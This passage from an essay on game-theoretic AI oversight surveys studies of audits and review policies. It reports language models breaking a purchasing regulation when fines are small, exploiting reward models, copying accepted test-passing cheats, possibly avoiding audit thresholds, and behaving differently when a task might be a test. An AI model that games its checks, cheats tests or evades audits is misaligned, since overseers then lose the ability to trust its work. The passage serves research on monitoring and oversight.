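The overseer can also hand the reviews to an auditor that has its own reasons to carry them out. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train two AI models together, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. Let g be the solver's gain from misbehaving and s the amount by which a successful audit lowers its reward. The auditor gets r for catching misbehaviour, pays c for each audit, and loses a further f if the work was honest. The two models' incentives balance only when

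probability of honest work = (r − c)/(r + f), and probability of an audit = g/s.

The inspection game corresponds to g = 1, s = 10, r = 5, c = 1 and f = 0, which gives the same equilibrium as before. A heavier punishment again doesn't make the solver more honest, but a larger reward for the auditor does. With r = 100, the solver is honest 99% of the time, and the audit rate stays at 1/10. If rewarding the auditor doesn't reduce the overseer's own payoff, the overseer gets 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × (−9.6) ≈ −0.2, which is close to the −0.1 it would get by committing.

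But the solver is indifferent at this balance, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that training doesn't generally settle there, because each model keeps adjusting to the other. So they had a separate program change the rewards during training. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. The experiments show that adapting rewards to both models can help, but they don't test how a model responds to a policy that an overseer has announced and will not change.

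### Does the AI know the policy?

An overseer that keeps its commitment may still gain nothing from it if the AI can't see the policy. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* that even slight noise in what the follower observes can destroy the value of committing to a pure policy. Conitzer's game from the first section shows how this can happen.

| | AI: Left | AI: Right |
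|---|---|---|
| **Overseer: Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Overseer: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The overseer gets 1 if both move at once and 2 if it visibly commits to Down. Now suppose the overseer's choice is still irreversible, but the AI misreads it 1% of the time. If the AI is certain that the overseer always chooses Down, it will treat any observation of Up as a misreading and play Right anyway. The overseer could then get 3 by choosing Up. So no equilibrium has the overseer always choosing Down, and the only equilibrium without randomisation is Up and Left, which gives the overseer 1. The same is true if the AI misreads the choice only once in a million times.

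Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. They show that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the overseer chooses Down 99% of the time and Up 1% of the time. The AI plays Right when it sees Down. When it sees Up, the observation is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the AI is indifferent between Left and Right and plays Left about 51% of the time. The overseer gets about 1.99 from either choice, so it is willing to randomise.

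This equilibrium again requires an indifferent AI to mix its actions in the right proportions, which the overseer can't enforce. Bagwell's equilibrium still exists, and van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how players select among equilibria to argue for theirs. Their reply shows that commitment can keep its value despite noise, but not that it always will.

Bagwell's argument also assumes that the AI knows what the overseer wants and trusts that knowledge over what it observes. An AI that took its observations at face value would play Right 99% of the time after a commitment to Down, and the overseer would get 1.98. In Muthukumar and Sahai's model, the AI that estimated a review rate from past reviews took its observations at face value too. If the AI is more suspicious, the overseer needs to prove its policy, for example by letting the AI check the software that selects work for review.

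In some security games, the overseer can use the same policy whether or not the AI sees it. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this for games in which every subset of a schedule is also a schedule and the attacker chooses a single target. In these games, every strong Stackelberg policy minimizes the attacker's best payoff, and the policies that do this are exactly the ones the defender can use in a Nash equilibrium.

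The earlier example with two tasks and one reviewer meets both conditions. The overseer reviews task 1 three quarters of the time with or without commitment. With commitment, it gets −1/4 if the AI breaks the tie by choosing task 1. Without commitment, the AI chooses each task half the time and the overseer gets −1/2. So an overseer that doesn't know whether the AI can see its policy still knows which policy to use, but doesn't know what payoff to expect.

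The result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In simulations, Korzhyk and colleagues found that with a single attack the Stackelberg policy was almost always a Nash policy, even when the condition on schedules failed, but with several attacks it often wasn't. An AI that can cheat on many tasks at once is closer to the case with several attacks.

The AI must know the policy, but it must not know in advance which pieces of work the overseer will check. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models an overseer that hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty can lead a misaligned AI to reveal itself during a test, or to behave well on real tasks in case they are tests. The method fails if the AI can recognise tests, just as random reviews failed when the AI saw how the overseer's coin landed.

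### Do AI systems best-respond to review?

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, come close to testing the response to an announced policy. They had 12 language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use suppliers with a certain environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts also described the chance of an audit and the fine. The last column of the table gives the audit probability at which the expected fine equals the saving.

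| Chance of an audit | Fine | Probability at which the fine cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

A model that only minimised the company's expected costs would break the rule when the fine was small and follow it when the fine was large. With the regulation worded as a command, Gemini 3 Flash fit this pattern, complying 34% of the time with the small fine and 100% with the large one. But it also complied 100% of the time when the prompt mentioned no fine, although breaking the rule then saved money at no stated risk. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, even with the small fine.

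When the regulation was worded as a neutral fact, mentioning the small fine lowered compliance in half of the models. Compliance fell from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Adding a penalty can't have this effect on a best-responder whose payoffs are otherwise unchanged, because it only makes breaking the rule less attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for.

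This is a more basic problem for the Stackelberg model than small mistakes or doubts about the review rate. In the model, the AI's payoffs are fixed, and the overseer's policy affects only what the AI expects to get. If announcing a weak penalty makes an AI care less about the rule itself, an overseer might get more compliance by stating the rule and saying nothing about enforcement. Announcing a strong policy may still help, as it did with Gemini.

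Other changes in behaviour fit the model better than they first seem to. When the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance with the small fine rose from 8% to 92%. A best-responder could react this way if it took the news as evidence that audits were more common than it had thought. With neutral wording and a small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every AI model when an employee said the order was urgent. The uncertified suppliers also delivered several days sooner, so urgency raised the gain from breaking the rule.

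The experiment is a limited test of best response. The prompts described the chance of an audit in words, so a model that complied when an audit was "unlikely" may have interpreted that word as a different probability than intended. The company, not the model, would have paid the fine. With only 25 trials per condition, each percentage is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026.

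Training can produce a different kind of response, because the AI may never be told the audit rate and may learn only from its rewards. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models on scores from an imperfect reward model, which the models learned to exploit. They replaced a random sample of these scores with a more reliable measure of quality and fined answers whose original score had been too high. They compared audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, setting the fines so that the rate times the fine was always the same.

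All three should about equally deter a best-responder that cares only about its average reward. But frequent, mild audits worked better. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model 71.4% of the time with audits at 20%, 67.2% with audits at 2%, and 66.6% with no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the models learn, because a rare but very large fine lets a few answers dominate a training update. Frequent audits also supply more reliable scores, but this seems to matter less, since replacing 5% of the scores without any fine raised the figure only to 68.0%.

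In the inspection game, raising the penalty from 9 to 99 let the overseer review a tenth as often. The audit experiment suggests that an overseer can't rely on a larger penalty to make up for fewer reviews when an AI learns about audits through training. But the experiment used models with only one to two billion parameters, and its result doesn't carry over directly to a capable AI that reads the policy and works out the expected penalty.

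Wang and colleagues also tried aiming audits at suspicious answers. A model could avoid these audits by staying below a threshold. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, an excess of 3.7%. Chance could explain the difference from random audits, so this is only weak evidence that the model had learned to avoid the audits.

An AI can also ignore a penalty because the overseer has misjudged what the AI wants. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which most of the agents that received a sanction offended again. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. It had instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. This is compatible with best response. If an AI gets as much from being caught as from complying, no review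 rate in the inspection game will make it comply. Because one agent received nearly all the sanctions, the study provides little evidence about how AI agents respond to sanctions in general.

### What happens when cheating gains nothing?

There is less evidence on ties. The middle fine in the purchasing experiment should come close to a tie, but only if the model reads "possible" as a probability of about one half. The suppliers also differed in quality and delivery time, so a model could have preferred one for other reasons.

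Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 AI agents, and some of the experiments bear indirectly on this question. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They were told to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified and not to write code that tricked the tests. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

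Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated anyway.

Ties offer one possible explanation. Rejecting a cheat removes the gain from cheating, but it doesn't make cheating worse than honest work that also fails. In the experiments where software assigned the labels, it rejected honest code too, because honest code failed the faulty test. An agent that cared only about acceptance and expected the checker to reject both kinds of code would be indifferent between them. An overseer that only rejects cheats would be relying on the agent to choose honest code despite the tie. It could break the tie by accepting a report that the test is faulty.

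Other results suggest that indifference isn't the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. This lowered the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%, so most still copied it even though the penalty should have given them a reason not to. The record also showed agents a method that passed the test, which they may have copied without weighing the consequences. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

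Vaid varied what the agents saw their teammates do and didn't tell them how likely a review was, so the experiments don't measure how agents respond to a review policy. They do show that one agent's response can depend on how the overseer treated another agent, which the game with one AI leaves out.

None of these experiments gave a model two options with exactly equal stated payoffs. A researcher could do this by giving a model the payoffs of the inspection game and stating the review rate as 9%, 10% or 11%. If the model cheats at 9% and complies at 11%, it is responding to the incentive, and its choices at 10% show how it breaks a tie. The researcher would also have to swap the order and labels of the two options. If the model's choice at 10% changed with them, it would be following neither the strong rule nor the weak one, and the order or labels would decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues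 took a similar precaution in their experiments by showing each pair of answers to the judge models in both orders.

### Who is the follower in proposals for AI?

When researchers apply these games to AI oversight, the follower is often a person or a company. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) proposes security games for three stages of an AI system's life. During training, an auditor decides which human feedback to recheck, and the attacker is someone who corrupts feedback. The paper cites evidence that tampering with 1–5% of the feedback can noticeably change a model's outputs. Before release, an organisation divides its reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. After release, a company decides which of its models should handle which tasks.

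Kim and colleagues say their approach focuses on people and institutions rather than treating the AI model as an agent. In the last two stages, the attacker can also stand for failures that nobody intends. Such failures have no payoffs to maximise, so the defender plans for the worst case. That makes the game zero-sum, so ties don't matter. Ties matter if the attacker is a person with other goals, but the paper's definition of the game includes no rule for breaking them.

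The proposal assumes that the attacker observes the defender's policy. Kim and colleagues defend this assumption as conservative, because a policy that works when some of it leaks should also work when less of it leaks. This is reasonable if the attacker uses what it learns only to find gaps. But in the inspection game, the overseer benefits when the AI sees the policy, so the assumption is optimistic there.

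Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a regulator that audits whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI system. Deleting the stored data isn't enough, because the system keeps what it learned from them. The company chooses a number ε, where a smaller ε means more thorough removal but a less accurate system. The regulator chooses how many tests m to run, and in the simplest version it detects a violation with probability

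1 − exp(−mε).

Ten tests catch a company that chose ε = 0.1 about 63% of the time, and one that chose ε = 0.5 more than 99% of the time. A company that gets caught pays a fine and has to remove the data properly. For every positive number of tests, the company has exactly one best ε, so the model needs no rule for ties. Unlike the AI in the inspection game, the company can respond to a small change in m with a small change in ε.

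Lin and colleagues compare audits that the regulator announces with audits it keeps secret. Announcing them always raises the regulator's overall payoff, but it can make compliance worse because the regulator may also care about the fines it collects, net of costs. A regulator that keeps its audits secret can't influence the company's choice, so it runs the number of tests that maximizes this surplus. If it announces the number and cares enough about the surplus, it will commit to fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the company will remove the data less thoroughly.

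In simulations, announced audits raised the regulator's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75%, compared with an auditing method that ignores how the company responds. The direction of these effects is more informative than their size, because such percentages depend heavily on where zero is set on the payoff scale and because Lin and colleagues calibrated the model on a small system that recognises handwritten digits.

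| Work | Who sets the policy | Follower | How ties are settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Auditor, evaluator or company using AI | Attacker, dishonest contributor or worst-case failure | No rule in the definition |
| Lin and colleagues | Regulator | Company running the AI system | No ties, since each policy has one best response |
| Das and colleagues | Auditor | People claiming a benefit | Against the auditor |
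| Agarwal and colleagues | Nobody commits to an audit rate | AI model that produces answers | Both models randomise in equilibrium |

Of these four, only Agarwal and colleagues treat the AI model itself as the party under review, and their auditor makes no commitment. A company has staff who can read a published policy and estimate the expected fine, so evidence that companies respond to audits wouldn't show that language models do. The purchasing experiment tests more directly whether a language model responds to audits.
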